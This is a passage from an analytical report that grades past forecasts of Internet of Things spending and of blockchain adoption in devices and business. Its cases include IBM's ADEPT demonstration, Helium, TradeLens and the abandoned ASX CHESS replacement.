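The bigger problem is that IDC's spending estimates are inconsistent. It estimated $737 billion for 2016 and only $742 billion for 2020, although it was reporting healthy growth. IDC's *Worldwide Spending on the Internet of Things* (2023) put spending at $805.7 billion in 2023, up 10.6% on the year before. That implies $728 billion for 2022, less than its estimate for 2020. IDC must have revised its earlier figures downwards or narrowed what it counted, and it did change its list of uses in 2023. If spending had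 grown by 10% a year from the 2014 figure, it would have reached about $1.16 trillion in 2020. The 2015 forecast would still have been much too high, with a ratio of 0.68.

IDC's forecasts also kept changing the year in which spending would pass $1 trillion. The first three dates below assume steady growth, either between IDC's published figures or at its published rate.

| When IDC made the forecast | Starting point | Spending passes $1 trillion |
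|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | $656 billion in 2014 | 2017 |
| January 2017 | $737 billion in 2016 | 2019 |
| June 2020 | $742 billion in 2020 | 2023 |
| June 2023 | $806 billion in 2023 | 2026 |
| 2025 | About $650 billion in 2025 | After 2029 |

The last row needs some explanation. IDC (2025) forecast just over $952 billion for 2029, under a new classification that counts only spending by businesses and other organisations. IDC's *Asia/Pacific Internet of Things Spending to Reach $355 Billion in 2029* (2025) gave $241 billion for 2025 for the Asia-Pacific region without Japan. If the region's share of world spending is the same in both years, the world total for 2025 was about $650 billion. Leaving out consumers lowers the total, but probably not by enough to matter much. In 2016 they were only the fourth-largest group of buyers, behind utilities, which spent $69 billion.

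Other firms' revenue estimates differ about as much as the device counts did. GlobalData put revenue at $760.9 billion in 2024 and expected $1.53 trillion in 2029, according to Verdict's *Global internet of things market to pass $1.5trn by 2029*. MarketsandMarkets' *IoT Market worth $1,004.24 billion by 2032* (2026) puts 2026 revenue at $606 billion, less than GlobalData's figure for 2024. Even on GlobalData's forecast, the fastest-growing of these, revenue would not reach $1.7 trillion until 2030, ten years later than IDC forecast.

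Mobile operators did worse than the totals suggest. They earned €0.31 a month from each device in 2025, 7% less than the year before, according to Berg Insight figures in Advanced Television. Many had hoped for a dollar a month. The number of connections grew by 11%, but revenue from them grew by only 5%, to €14.5 billion. Connected devices brought in between 1% and 4% of the largest operators' service revenue.

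IDC put spending on the IoT in 2020 at $742 billion, almost exactly McKinsey's low estimate of the benefits that year. If both figures are right, users as a group gained about as much as they spent, which would largely explain why so many manufacturers stopped at a pilot. If McKinsey's high estimate is right, users gained a little over twice what they spent. The comparison is crude because the firms define the IoT differently and equipment bought in one year keeps producing benefits in later years.

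### A range wide enough to hit

The 2020 figure of $1.6 trillion falls within the range of $1.1 trillion to $3.6 trillion from McKinsey's 2015 model. The model could therefore be called roughly right, though the range may be too wide for this to show much accuracy. The forecasts for the nine settings are a better test than the total, because each setting had its own range.

If the midpoint of each 2021 range is taken as the outcome, only health, cities and offices fell within their 2015 ranges for 2020. Homes came in above their range, and the other five settings came in below theirs. The hits for health and cities don't show much skill, because those two ranges were the widest of the nine. The top of the range was nine times the bottom for health and six times for cities. Using the top of each 2021 range, as McKinsey did in its text, raises the number of hits to six. The sceptic is therefore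 not quite right either, because the ranges could be wrong, and six of the nine were when judged by the midpoints.

The total did better than its parts partly because McKinsey added the nine low estimates to get the bottom of the range and the nine high ones to get the top. Reaching either end would require every setting to go badly or every setting to go well. If the errors in the nine settings were independent, the standard rule for combining them (add the squares of the half-widths, then take the square root) would give a range of about $1.8 trillion to $2.9 trillion for 2020. All of McKinsey's later figures for that year fall below it. McKinsey could reasonably reply that the errors were not independent, because slow adoption held back most settings at once, and that a forecaster who expects shared causes of error should give a wider range. But then a result near the bottom means that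 the shared assumption about adoption was wrong.

The error is easier to see by comparing midpoints. The new midpoint is half the old one for 2020 and 0.61 of the old one for 2025. Forecasts of device numbers for 2020 and 2021 missed by similar amounts, but each was a single number, so everyone could see the miss.

McKinsey's publicised forecast was for 2025, and the firm does not appear to have measured that year. In July 2026 its web article on the review still gave the 2021 projection of $2.8 trillion to $6.3 trillion. That projection and the 2015 forecast overlap between $3.9 trillion and $6.3 trillion. A rough estimate for 2025 starts from McKinsey's highest figure for 2020, $1.6 trillion, and assumes that value grew in line with the number of devices. IoT Analytics' device count rose by a factor of 1.8 in those five years, which would give $2.9 trillion, or 74% of the bottom of the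 2015 range. To reach that bottom, the average device would have had to produce about a third more value in 2025 than in 2020. That is possible if many of the stalled pilots finally became full systems, but the spending figures show no sign of it.

McKinsey's 2021 projection required value to grow by about 31% a year from 2020 to 2025, whereas the 2015 model had assumed between 25% and 29% for the same five years. Patel and colleagues had lowered the 2020 estimates and then assumed faster growth from them.

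## Why devices were expected to need blockchains

In September 2014, when forecasters typically expected 25 to 50 billion connected devices by 2020, IBM argued that the servers behind them would not be able to cope. *Device democracy*, by Paul Brody and Veena Pureswaran, proposed that devices should coordinate themselves through a blockchain instead. IBM's argument had five steps:

1. The number of devices will grow from billions to hundreds of billions.
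2. Manufacturers can't afford to run central servers for all of them. People replace their phones every 18 to 36 months, but they expect a door lock to last for years or decades, and they pay for it only once.
3. People no longer trust central operators, because Edward Snowden's disclosures showed how much governments and companies could see.
4. A blockchain can register devices, check who may use them and record their agreements without an operator that everyone has to trust.
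5. Devices that can make contracts and payments will trade with one another, so each one can become "a self-contained business".

In *Blockchain for IoT*, Makhdoom, Abolhasan and Ni cited IBM's view that the Internet of Things had to move from a costly centralised design to a self-managing one.

The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. If central servers are too expensive and nobody trusts them, manufacturers need an alternative, but it doesn't have to be a blockchain, since a box in the owner's house could do the same job. IBM's evidence for the fifth step was also odd. Its examples of efficient markets in physical things were Uber, Airbnb and the airline booking system Sabre, and a single company runs each of those.

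Brody's account suggests that the blockchain was a later addition to the project. He told Doom (2023), in *Future of Finance*, that the project began when a Samsung manager warned him that cloud costs would bankrupt the company. Brody reasoned that the processor in a phone or a smart light bulb sits idle 99% of the time, so the devices could do the servers' work. About halfway through the project, colleagues suggested using Bitcoin's technology.

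### The washing machine that bought detergent

IBM and Samsung built a prototype called ADEPT (Autonomous Decentralized Peer-to-Peer Telemetry) and showed it at a Las Vegas trade fair in January 2015. IBM's *Empowering the edge*, published that April, explains how ADEPT combined three existing protocols, or rules for how computers communicate. Telehash carried encrypted messages between devices. BitTorrent distributed large files such as software updates, with devices passing pieces to each other so that the manufacturer didn't have to send every copy. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts, registered the devices, stored their contracts and handled payments. IBM used an early test version because Ethereum's public network did not open until July 2015.

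In IBM's summary of the demonstrations, software in a Samsung W9000 washing machine detected that detergent was running low. The machine found an existing contract with a retailer on the blockchain, sent the retailer an order over Telehash and paid through the contract on Ethereum. The retailer checked the contract, received the money, created the order and sent back the delivery details, and the owner got a notification. Nobody approved the purchase when it happened, so it was a machine purchase, but a limited one because the machine did not choose the retailer or negotiate the terms. IBM imagined a later version in which retailers would bid for the order and appliances would choose among the bids.

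In the electricity demonstration, the washing machine received a warning that the price of power was about to rise, and sent the television a request to switch off. It was peak viewing time, when the owner had ruled out switching the television off, so the television rejected the request. It then offered to pay the washing machine to delay its cycle by three hours, and the washing machine accepted.

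This is a clever demonstration but not much of a market, because the same household owned both machines and was paying itself. The saving came entirely from running the wash later, which a timer, or one program controlling both appliances, could have done without any payment. A trade between different owners would at least give them a reason to keep accounts. IBM also described one of these, in which the washing machine got a week's electricity from a community power grid in return for free washes for the neighbours.

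The remaining two demonstrations involved less buying by machines. In one, a washing machine detected a failing air filter and ordered a replacement, but the warranty covered it, so there was nothing to pay. In the other, advertisers bought time on large display screens, and the screens' owner reviewed the advertisements and confirmed the payments.

IBM was fairly open about the obstacles. In a draft of the ADEPT paper, quoted in CoinDesk's *IBM Reveals Proof of Concept for Blockchain-Powered Internet of Things* (2015), it acknowledged that there was no agreed way to make a blockchain large enough for hundreds of billions of devices. In the April report, it also listed unsolved problems with security, coordination, identity and privacy. It expected many commercial systems to combine central and distributed control, a more modest goal than the "democracy" of seven months earlier. Even so,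 it advised companies against waiting for others to go first.

Brody left IBM in January 2015, the month of the demonstration (Fortune, 2015). IBM kept some interest in the idea and won a patent on self-servicing ADEPT devices in October 2018 (Walsh, 2018, *Autonomous Devices in Blockchain-Based IoT Systems*). But there is no sign that ADEPT became a product. CoinDesk later reported that IBM had laid off most of its blockchain services staff.

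### Central servers coped

IBM's "hundreds of billions" of devices were decades away. A chart in *Device democracy* shows 25 billion devices in 2020 and more than 100 billion in 2050. The 2020 figure was about twice the outcome, but the 2050 figure could still be right. The total would reach about 100 billion by 2050 if it grew 6.4% a year from the 21.1 billion devices that IoT Analytics counted at the end of 2025. But IBM used this mid-century forecast to argue that executives should redesign their systems straight away.

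Central servers have handled the number of devices connected so far. IoT Analytics reports that Amazon and Microsoft each manage several billion. The basic service is also cheap. Amazon's published US prices have been 8 cents per million minutes of connection and $1 per million messages. At those prices, a door lock that stays connected all year and sends 100 messages a day would cost its manufacturer about 8 cents a year, or $1.60 over twenty years. IBM expected connected doorknobs to sell for as little as $20, so the manufacturer would notice this cost but could afford it.

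The 8 cents doesn't include storing video or paying the engineers who find and fix security faults. IBM was right that paying those engineers is a problem for a company that sells a lock once and has to support it for decades. A blockchain doesn't remove that cost, because somebody still has to write each security fix, even if BitTorrent can deliver it to a million locks. IBM hoped manufacturers could hand maintenance over to "a community of self-maintaining devices", but ADEPT did not show how a device could repair its own software.

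Three months after *Device democracy*, IDC (2014) made nearly the opposite forecast. It expected service providers' platforms to host more than 90% of all IoT data within five years, because cloud computing would make the work simpler. Nobody seems to have measured that share, but IDC got the direction right. The Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, found in its *IoT Developer Survey 2019 Results* (2019) that public clouds were gaining share from companies' own servers. Amazon's cloud was the most popular, used by 34% of developers for IoT work.

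Distrust of central operators did not have the effect IBM expected either. Voice assistants, which usually send recordings of people's speech to a company's servers, became popular enough that McKinsey cited them when it raised its estimate of the value of connected homes. The share of developers who named privacy as a main concern rose from 19% to 23% between 2019 and 2020, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *2020 IoT Developer Survey Key Findings* (2020). But Amazon, Microsoft and Google all gained cloud users over the same year.

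### What a blockchain could do for a light bulb

The blockchains of the time were far too slow for billions of devices. Bitcoin handled about 3 transactions a second, according to The Security Ledger (2016). If IBM's 25 billion devices had shared it, each could have made one transaction about every 264 years. Ethereum handled around 15 a second, which would have allowed each device one transaction about every 50 years.

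Storage was just as difficult, because every full copy must contain every transaction. Bitcoin's record had already passed 100 gigabytes and was growing by about 1 megabyte every ten minutes, with each transaction taking up some 560 bytes. At that size, one transaction a day from each of 25 billion devices would add 14 terabytes a day to every full copy. A large company's data centre could store that much, but a light bulb or washing machine could not.

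ADEPT dealt with this by giving devices different amounts of work. Light switches and small sensors would store only their own addresses and balances, and would get anything else from a trusted device. Washing machines and refrigerators would keep part of the record, perhaps a few days of it. Large servers owned by companies, which IBM called peer exchanges, could keep the full record, match buyers with sellers and check for fraud.

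The design was sensible, but it brought back much of what IBM had wanted to remove. A light switch still had to rely on a trusted device, and a company server that held the full record and ran the marketplace looked a lot like a central operator. TechTarget's *Six challenges facing blockchain and IoT convergence* describes a similar problem in commercial blockchain services, many of which ran in the cloud.

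Fees were another obstacle. The fee on a public blockchain depends mainly on how busy the network is, not on the value of the purchase. In December 2017 the average Bitcoin fee briefly passed $50, several times the price of a box of detergent. Some newer blockchains now process thousands of transactions a second for less than a cent each, so cost and speed no longer rule out small payments by devices. Household appliances still don't trade with one another, which suggests a lack of demand was the bigger problem. Brody told Doom that even his team joked about having no idea which connected services people would pay for.

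A faster blockchain also can't verify that a sensor's reading is true. When ADEPT's washing machine reported a failing air filter, the repair company could check the warranty on the blockchain, but not the fault. A broken sensor would have produced the same request, as would an owner who had tampered with the machine to get free parts. To confirm the fault, the company needs a second sensor, tamper-resistant hardware or a visit from a technician. Each adds expense, and both sides also have to trust the technician.

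### Devices that outlived their services

IBM's best prediction was about abandoned devices. *Device democracy* warned that companies would find the market for connected products easy to enter and very hard to leave, because customers would keep using the products long after the company lost interest. In April 2016, owners of Revolv home hubs, which controlled lights and other appliances, learned that the company behind the hubs would shut them down. The Eclectic Light Company's *Sweet talk and salutory reminders* (2016) called the decision "inexcusable, but hardly surprising". IoT Now later asked whether Philips and Sonos customers would accept lights and music equipment that lasted only as long as a smartphone.

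By 2020, companies that suddenly discontinued products or started charging for them may have been putting consumers off. In the Eclipse Foundation's survey, the share of developers working on home automation fell from 22% to 19% in a year. The foundation suggested this as the reason but offered no evidence for it.

The same thing happened to businesses on a larger scale. Many companies ran their devices through an IoT platform, which is software that connects devices, collects their data and sends them updates. According to IoT Analytics, hundreds of companies launched these platforms partly because of McKinsey's $11 trillion forecast and Ericsson's forecast of 50 billion devices, and there were 620 platforms by 2019. Google announced in August 2022 that it was leaving the market, which left customers rushing to find alternatives, and SAP left the same year. IBM, which had predicted the problem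 in 2014, left in 2023, and Bosch left in 2024.

The customers mostly moved to larger central operators. Five big cloud companies held 60% of the market for general-purpose platforms in 2024, up from 39% in 2020. These companies are less likely to disappear than a start-up, but they can still end a service, as Google did. A former Microsoft product manager told IoT Analytics that IoT services "don't make enough money", which is similar to IBM's earlier point about thin margins.

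Homes had a simpler remedy than a blockchain. *Your hub should be local and open* (2016), from the free home-automation project Home Assistant, argued that a hub should work without the internet and that its software should be open, so that other people could maintain it if the company stopped. This design would have saved the Revolv hubs. Registering them on a blockchain would have saved them only if someone had also replaced the software and servers they depended on.

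### Forecasts of blockchains on devices

In its predictions for 2017, IDC forecast that 20% of IoT deployments would have basic blockchain services by 2019. This was a forecast about record-keeping between companies rather than appliances making their own payments. Birkhead (2017), who worked for the security company Bayshore Networks, gave the example of a manufacturer sharing production logs with equipment makers and regulators to settle disputes faster.

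The closest evidence comes from the Eclipse Foundation's surveys, which asked developers which security technologies they used. *IoT Developer Survey Results* (2018) reports that 11% used blockchain, and the share rose to 14% in 2019 and 22% in 2020. If developers' answers are a fair guide to deployments, IDC's forecast has a ratio of 0.7 and came true about a year late, which would make it one of the better forecasts of the period.

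There are good reasons to doubt those answers. The share of developers using encrypted communication, the most common technology on the list, fell from 57% in 2018 to 38% in 2019. Developers surely did not abandon encryption that quickly, so the two surveys must have reached different kinds of people. Anyone could take part, and in 2020 the organisers promoted the survey to members of a working group on the Tangle, a blockchain-like ledger made by the IOTA Foundation. They then cited the rise to 22% as proof that the group was relevant. Nearly half of the participants had two years' experience or less.

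Blockchains accounted for very little IoT spending, however. IoT Analytics estimated that companies were spending $174 million a year on industrial and IoT blockchains around the start of 2019. IDC had put all IoT spending at just over $800 billion in 2017, so blockchains received about one dollar in every 4,600. If 20% of deployments had really used blockchains, and those deployments were of average size, they would have spent about 0.1% of their budgets on them. Either the true share of deployments was much lower or most of the projects were tiny. Even the $573 million that IoT Analytics forecast for 2023 would have been less than a thousandth of IDC's estimate of IoT spending that year.

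Gartner (2019) announced in December that blockchain adoption was "booming". It had surveyed more than 500 US managers responsible for IoT projects, and 75% of the IoT adopters said they already used blockchain or planned to adopt it by the end of 2020. Of the blockchain adopters, 86% were combining it with IoT in some project. Ledger Insights reported that only 10% of those surveyed had no plans to use blockchain.

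Gartner's 75% has the same weakness as IBM's survey of banks, since it combines companies that had done something with companies that meant to, and it doesn't separate small trials from full systems. The figure may accurately reflect what managers said, but it looks far too high as a forecast for the end of 2020, because even the Eclipse Foundation's generous figure for that year was 22%. However, Gartner asked American managers, while the Eclipse Foundation surveyed developers, most of whom lived outside North America and half of whom worked for organisations with fewer than 100 people.

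| Forecast | Nearest evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2014: devices share the cloud's work from 2025 | Five cloud companies' share of general-purpose platforms rose from 39% to 60% between 2020 and 2024 | At least 1 year late, and moving the wrong way |
| IDC, 2014: providers' platforms host over 90% of IoT data by 2019 | Public clouds gained users, but nobody published the share of data | Right direction, amount cannot be graded |
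| IDC, for 2017: 20% of IoT deployments have blockchain services by 2019 | 14% of surveyed developers used a blockchain or similar ledger in 2019 | 0.7, probably much too generous |
| Gartner, 2019: 75% of US IoT adopters use or plan to use blockchain by the end of 2020 | 22% of surveyed developers worldwide used one in mid-2020 | About 0.3 if read as a forecast |
| Gartner, 2019: the combination matures in 5 to 10 years | No definition of maturity | Cannot be graded |

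Other predictions were too vague for the table. ABI Research (2017) thought blockchain could "perhaps radically transform" all kinds of interactions, and BCG expected companies to improve their existing processes first. The research firm Forrester was more careful. Its *Blockchain And IoT* (November 2016) judged that suitable systems were "not available or even feasible today", but still advised companies to start work. Its later report *Many Blockchain Use Cases Need IoT To Succeed, And More* complained of "vanity projects" that seemed intended mainly to get both buzzwords into the headlines. Such projects would have counted towards Gartner's 75%.

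### Slock.it and IOTA

The German start-up Slock.it tried to build the economy that IBM had described. One of its founders, Stephan Tual, had been on the Ethereum team that IBM thanked for help with ADEPT. Slock.it planned a lock controlled by a smart contract. A visitor would pay the rent and a deposit into the contract, the lock would open for the visitor's phone, and the contract would return the deposit at the end of the rental. The owner of a flat or a bicycle could rent it out without a company like Airbnb in the middle.

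To raise money, Slock.it's founders wrote the code for The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts on Ethereum. It collected about $150 million in 2016 before an attacker used a flaw in the code to drain roughly a third of it. Ethereum's developers and users changed the blockchain to recover the money, but the fund never financed the locks.

In 2019 Blockchains LLC, a Nevada company that planned to build a city run on Ethereum, bought Slock.it for an undisclosed sum. The main attraction was Incubed, software that let appliances and vehicles use Ethereum with very little bandwidth and power, according to Slashdot's *Blockchain Firm Planning To Build 'Smart City' Buys Slock.it*. Two of the founders took senior technical jobs at Blockchains. Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Blockchains, LLC acquires German blockchain development company* reported that the companies expected to expand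 their development teams substantially. The European Commission's *Slock.it* (2020) page still carried a company description with the promise to enable "the economy of things". In October 2021 Blockchains withdrew its proposal for a self-governing district in Nevada, and the city has not been built.

IOTA was designed to avoid transaction fees. In its original design, a device had to check two earlier transactions before adding its own, so nobody had to be paid to do the checking. In 2018, Volkswagen demonstrated a way to record cars' software updates on IOTA. In 2019, Jaguar Land Rover announced tests of a wallet that would earn IOTA tokens when a car reported potholes or traffic, and spend them on tolls, parking and charging. Neither company appears to have put these systems into the cars it sells.

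The network also depended on a central computer, the Coordinator, which the IOTA Foundation ran to confirm transactions. When thieves stole tokens from users' wallets in February 2020, the foundation switched the Coordinator off and payments stopped for nearly a month, during which a car could not have paid tolls through IOTA. In May 2025 IOTA moved to a design without the Coordinator, in which token holders choose the computers that confirm transactions. Transactions now carry fees, which IOTA had originally promised to avoid. Much of IOTA's recent work has been on customs and trade documents, which are closer to IDC's shared production logs than to cars with wallets.

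### Paying people to run hardware

Helium is probably the best evidence that part of the idea survived. Since 2019 it has paid people in tokens to install small radio stations, called hotspots, in their homes and offices. The first hotspots relayed readings from low-power sensors, such as trackers and water meters. Customers paid a fixed $0.00001 for each 24-byte message, far too little for a card payment. By 2022 people had set up nearly a million hotspots, without a telecoms company renting sites or sending out engineers. IBM had predicted something like this network, which used spare capacity in equipment with many owners and kept its accounts on a blockchain.

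The supply of Helium hotspots grew much faster than the demand for their service. In July 2022 the investor Liron Shapira pointed out that customers paid only about $6,500 a month for data. Spread over a million hotspots, that is less than a cent each, so nearly all of the owners' rewards came from newly issued tokens, whose value depended on what other people would pay for them. The sensor problem also recurred, as some owners faked their hotspots' locations to collect rewards for coverage that didn't exist. Helium had hotspots check one another by radio, but groups of cheats could fake those signals too, and the project resorted to a list of banned hotspots.

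Helium found better customers when it turned from sensors to phones. It now also pays people to run Wi-Fi hotspots that carry mobile data, and in April 2025 AT&T agreed to let its subscribers connect through them. Phone companies have a reason to pay for this because it reduces the data their own masts have to carry. The hotspots earn money automatically, but people decide where to put them, and the buyers are phone companies and their subscribers rather than other machines.

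## Smart contracts and shared ledgers in business

Forecasters expected companies to put their records and contracts on blockchains even where no connected device was involved. Gartner thought this would add trillions of dollars of value by 2030, and most respondents to a World Economic Forum survey expected blockchains to hold a tenth of world GDP by 2025. Large companies built such systems, but three of the best known had ended by early 2023.

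### A flight-delay claim on a blockchain

In September 2017 the French insurer AXA launched Fizzy, which insured passengers against late flights between Paris and the United States. In an example from the Futures Centre, a €5 policy paid €100 if the plane was two hours late. AXA recorded each purchase in a smart contract on Ethereum. The contract read outside flight databases and triggered the compensation. The money went to the customer's bank account, according to Ledger Insights' *AXA withdraws blockchain flight delay compensation experiment*.

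The Law Gazette reported that AXA also described the policy as legally binding, so the customer had a legal contract as well as a smart one. A court enforcing a legal contract can hear evidence about what happened and what the parties meant, while a smart contract acts only on the data it receives. If the database had recorded a three-hour delay as one hour, the program would not have triggered a payment, but the passenger might still have won the €100 in court by proving when the plane landed. The program also couldn't move money between bank accounts, so the passenger relied on AXA to pay.

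Anyone can read Ethereum, a public blockchain, so a customer could in principle check that AXA had not changed the terms after selling the policy. In *French insurer adds fizz to flight delay cover* (Sit, 2017), Laurent Benichou, who ran the project, said AXA had handed the compensation decision to an independent network. If AXA had used a shared business ledger with some airlines and other insurers, only those companies could have made the check, and the passenger would have had to trust them.

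Companies often prefer shared ledgers that only approved companies can join, because they can hide prices and customers' names from outsiders and know who runs each computer. But if the approved companies already trust one operator, that operator can keep the record in an ordinary database.

### Three projects and how they ended

AXA took Fizzy off the market at the end of 2019. It told Artificial Lawyer that the product had missed its commercial targets because demand was too weak and AXA had not found the right way to distribute it (*AXA Scraps Fizzy Insurance Smart Contract…But Still Interested in the Tech*, 2020). According to Ledger Insights, Benichou blamed the travel industry, saying its appetite was too weak "whatever form fizzy was suggested". He had told Sit in 2017 that European law already made airlines compensate passengers for long delays, which removed some of Fizzy's value.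 AXA did not say how much the project cost.

Another part of the company, AXA Climate, went on selling policies that pay when an outside measurement passes a set level. It said it might add blockchains later to speed up the payments. Automatic compensation therefore continued without the tamper-proof record. That record mainly protected customers against an insurer altering its own policies, which probably worried few people buying €5 of cover.

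IBM and the Danish shipping company Maersk launched TradeLens, a shared ledger for container shipping, in 2018. Shipping lines, ports and customs offices added events and documents to a common record, so each could see where a container was and whether its papers were in order. By mid-2019, five of the six largest ocean carriers were using it, according to ABI Research. IBM's *Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express Complete TradeLens Integration* (2021) reported more than 300 organisations and 42 million container shipments on TradeLens by June 2021.

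On 29 November 2022, Maersk (2022) announced that TradeLens would close and that it planned to take the platform offline by the end of March 2023. Maersk said the technology worked, but not all of the industry had joined, so TradeLens could not meet its financial targets as an independent business. Neither Maersk nor its partner IBM published what it had spent.

TradeLens seems to have attracted enough traffic, but earning money from it was apparently much harder. Ken Lyon of the research firm Ti Insight put the total it had handled at more than 70 million containers around the time of the closure. That means about 40% of all the containers TradeLens ever handled came in its last year and a half.

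Bertrand Chen, who ran the rival shipping network GSBN, explained TradeLens's shutdown in Ledger Insights' *Shipping network GSBN responds to TradeLens blockchain shutdown*. He said that Maersk alone paid for TradeLens and hoped to profit from the data, and that other companies saw the platform as Maersk's. He said its main product, container tracking, also competed with start-ups that offered the same service without a blockchain. These start-ups raised a lot of money during the pandemic shipping boom, and freight companies trusted them more because no shipping line owned them.

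Chen thought the business had failed, not the blockchain, but Chen also sold blockchain services and so had an interest in defending the technology. But a 2025 case study by Najati, *Exploring the failure factors of blockchain adopting projects*, also blamed weak engagement, unclear governance and worries about confidentiality. A tamper-proof record couldn't resolve a shipping line's concerns about giving its data to a business owned by a large competitor.

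The Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) had a different problem, because everyone already accepted it as the central operator. Its CHESS system records who owns Australian shares and completes trades in them. ASX began looking for a replacement in 2015, when CHESS was about 20 years old, and chose a shared ledger with software from Digital Asset. On 10 February 2022, ASX told investors that the project was "progressing well" towards a launch in April 2023. About six weeks later, it warned of a likely delay.

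On 17 November 2022, ASX stopped work on its distributed-ledger replacement for CHESS and wrote off A$245–255 million (ASX, 2022). Trading firms had spent roughly another A$100 million preparing their own systems, according to Finextra's *ASX takes A$250m hit after scrapping DLT-based Chess replacement project*. The decision followed an outside review by Accenture, *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022), which found that only 63% of the software was ready for testing. Planned repairs would affect about 45% of the functions that Digital Asset had already delivered.

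Some of the trouble came from how a distributed ledger works. Each transaction had to travel from the application to the ledger and back, which took time. The system saved time by processing many transactions at once, but two trades that changed the same broker's holding of the same share could conflict. Developers had to group such trades or process them one after another, and the ledger limited the size of a group.

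Accenture also saw little benefit to users from running all the business rules on the ledger, since ASX guaranteed the data. About six years into the project, it advised ASX to think harder about why it needed a way for many computers to agree when one company ran the market. But Accenture found that the smart contract code was high quality, and it put much of the blame on poor coordination between ASX and Digital Asset. Euromoney's *What went wrong with the ASX blockchain landmark?* adds that Deutsche Börse and the Swiss exchange SIX have working blockchain systems, though ASX had attempted something more complex.

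ASX is replacing CHESS with a packaged product from Tata Consultancy Services. The first part went live on 20 April 2026 and cost about A$125 million. ASX's *CHESS public roadmap update report* gives 2029 as the date for the second part, six years after the blockchain version was due. FX News Group's *ASX announces implementation plan for Release 2 of CHESS system* puts the cost of the second part at A$270–320 million.

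In 2026, Australia's Federal Court fined the exchange A$20.5 million for the "progressing well" statement, according to ASIC's *ASX ordered to pay $20.5 million penalty for misleading conduct* (2026). Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court penalises Australian share market operator over misleading statement* (2026) reported that ASX admitted it had lacked reasonable grounds for the statement. The regulator has also made ASX hold an extra A$150 million in capital after the failed overhaul and several later outages, according to The Straits Times' *Australia’s ASX says ‘turning point’ reached after trading outages* (2026).

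### How many companies adopted blockchains

Two thirds of the banks in IBM's 2016 survey expected to have blockchains in commercial production by the end of 2018. Nobody appears to have followed up with those banks to check the forecast. One discouraging sign is that we.trade, a trade-finance blockchain owned by 12 European banks, closed in May 2022 after failing to raise enough capital, according to the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2022).

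Wider surveys also found much less enthusiasm than IBM's. Furlonger and Uzureau (2022), two Gartner analysts, reported that between 2016 and 2021 an average of 45% of chief information officers said their organisations had no interest in blockchain. In Gartner's 2019 survey of managers responsible for IoT projects, only 10% had no plans to use it. Managers who run experimental projects are likely to be planning more experiments than chief information officers are.

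Furlonger and Uzureau treated the 45% as a sign that executives were falling behind. They urged companies to act at once and cited TradeLens as an example of blockchain solving problems that conventional technology could not. Less than nine months later, Maersk announced the closure of TradeLens.

Gartner's *Blockchain Technology*, an online guide for executives, predicted that by 2023 blockchains would help move and track $2 trillion of goods and services a year. The guide also quotes ASX's chief information officer thanking Gartner for helping ASX as an "early adopter".

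Gartner's forecast that blockchains would track $2 trillion of goods a year by 2023 was more plausible than it sounds. Between June 2021 and its closure, TradeLens handled about 19 million containers a year. Assuming a round average of $50,000 of goods per container, it tracked nearly $1 trillion of goods a year, almost half of Gartner's total, even though it failed commercially. The forecast was probably wrong for 2023, because TradeLens was due to go offline that March and no comparable network replaced it, but nobody published a total for all blockchains that could confirm this.

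Gartner's most sceptical forecast did better. In mid-2019, Gartner (2019) predicted that by 2021, 90% of companies' existing blockchain platforms would need replacing within 18 months to stay competitive and secure. It warned that many executives overestimated the technology's short-term benefits. Fizzy, TradeLens and the ASX project all existed at the time and later ended. But these are famous failures, not a fair sample, so they can't confirm the 90% figure. "Require replacement" is also hard to test, because a company can keep using an outdated system for years.

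Even this forecast was too optimistic in one respect. Gartner told suppliers to prepare for "rapid evolution" and early obsolescence, which suggests it expected companies to replace old blockchains with better ones. Instead, AXA and Maersk closed their systems without moving them to a newer blockchain, and ASX bought a conventional product.

### What "business value" would have to mean

The same press release forecast that blockchain would add just over $176 billion of business value by 2025 and more than $3.1 trillion by 2030. Gartner called this a "recent forecast", but Unlock Blockchain (2017) had published both numbers in October 2017. In May 2018 a Gartner adviser opened a briefing for a Minnesota broadband task force with the 2025 figure. She followed it with "Will you own the gold mine? Or be undermined?" on her slide in *Blockchain and Crypto Currencies* (Stoudt-Hansen, 2018).

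In October 2019, Gartner (2019) repeated the forecast of $3.1 trillion for 2030 but said half of it would come by 2025. That $1.55 trillion is almost nine times the $176 billion the company had forecast for 2025 a few months earlier.

The two forecasts seem inconsistent, even if the $176 billion was for a single year and the $1.55 trillion was a running total. BIIA's *Top blockchain challenges for CIOs* does describe the $176 billion forecast for 2025 as annual. But blockchains would have had to add that much every year for almost nine years to reach $1.55 trillion by 2025, and Gartner expected value to grow to $176 billion only in 2025.

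A more basic problem is that the phrase "business value added" is ambiguous. Suppose a supermarket and its suppliers put their invoices on a shared ledger and save $10 million a year on disputes. An ordinary shared database would have saved them $9 million, and the ledger costs $2 million a year more to run. The value added by the blockchain could be $10 million (the whole saving), $1 million (the extra saving) or minus $1 million (the extra saving less the extra cost). A grader would need to know which one Gartner meant, and would then need the same figures from thousands of companies, most of which never built an ordinary database for comparison.

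Suppliers' revenue is much easier to measure. ABI Research's *Blockchain and Distributed Ledger Technologies on Bumpy but Sure Path* (2023) forecast that the blockchain technology market would reach $25 billion by 2027. If customers spent that much in 2025, a generous assumption, they would have needed $7 of benefit per dollar to reach $176 billion and $62 per dollar to reach $1.55 trillion. The first return is unlikely and the second is close to impossible, though public blockchains may create some benefits that don't appear in suppliers' sales.

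Gartner does not appear to have published a measured total for 2025. The public summary of Gartner's *Emerging Tech* (2024) gives no overall value, but it says that selected uses, such as tracking goods and selling data, will survive the blockchain "winter".

### A tenth of world GDP

In the World Economic Forum's 2015 survey, 57.9% of respondents expected 10% of global GDP to be "stored" on blockchains by 2025. The average expected date was 2027, according to CoinDesk's *World Economic Forum Survey Projects Blockchain 'Tipping Point' by 2023*. GDP measures a year's output, which can't be stored, so the Forum seems to have meant that assets on blockchains would be worth 10% of a year's GDP. It gave the starting point as $20 billion of bitcoin, or 0.025% of a world GDP of about $80 trillion. The $20 billion figure was too high, since all bitcoin was worth about $3 billion to $4 billion in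 2015.

Following the Forum's example, a grader could count the market value of all crypto assets, which was roughly $3 trillion at the end of 2025. World GDP was about $117 trillion a year, so the share was 2.6% and the ratio was 0.26. Both have probably fallen since, because crypto prices dropped in 2026.

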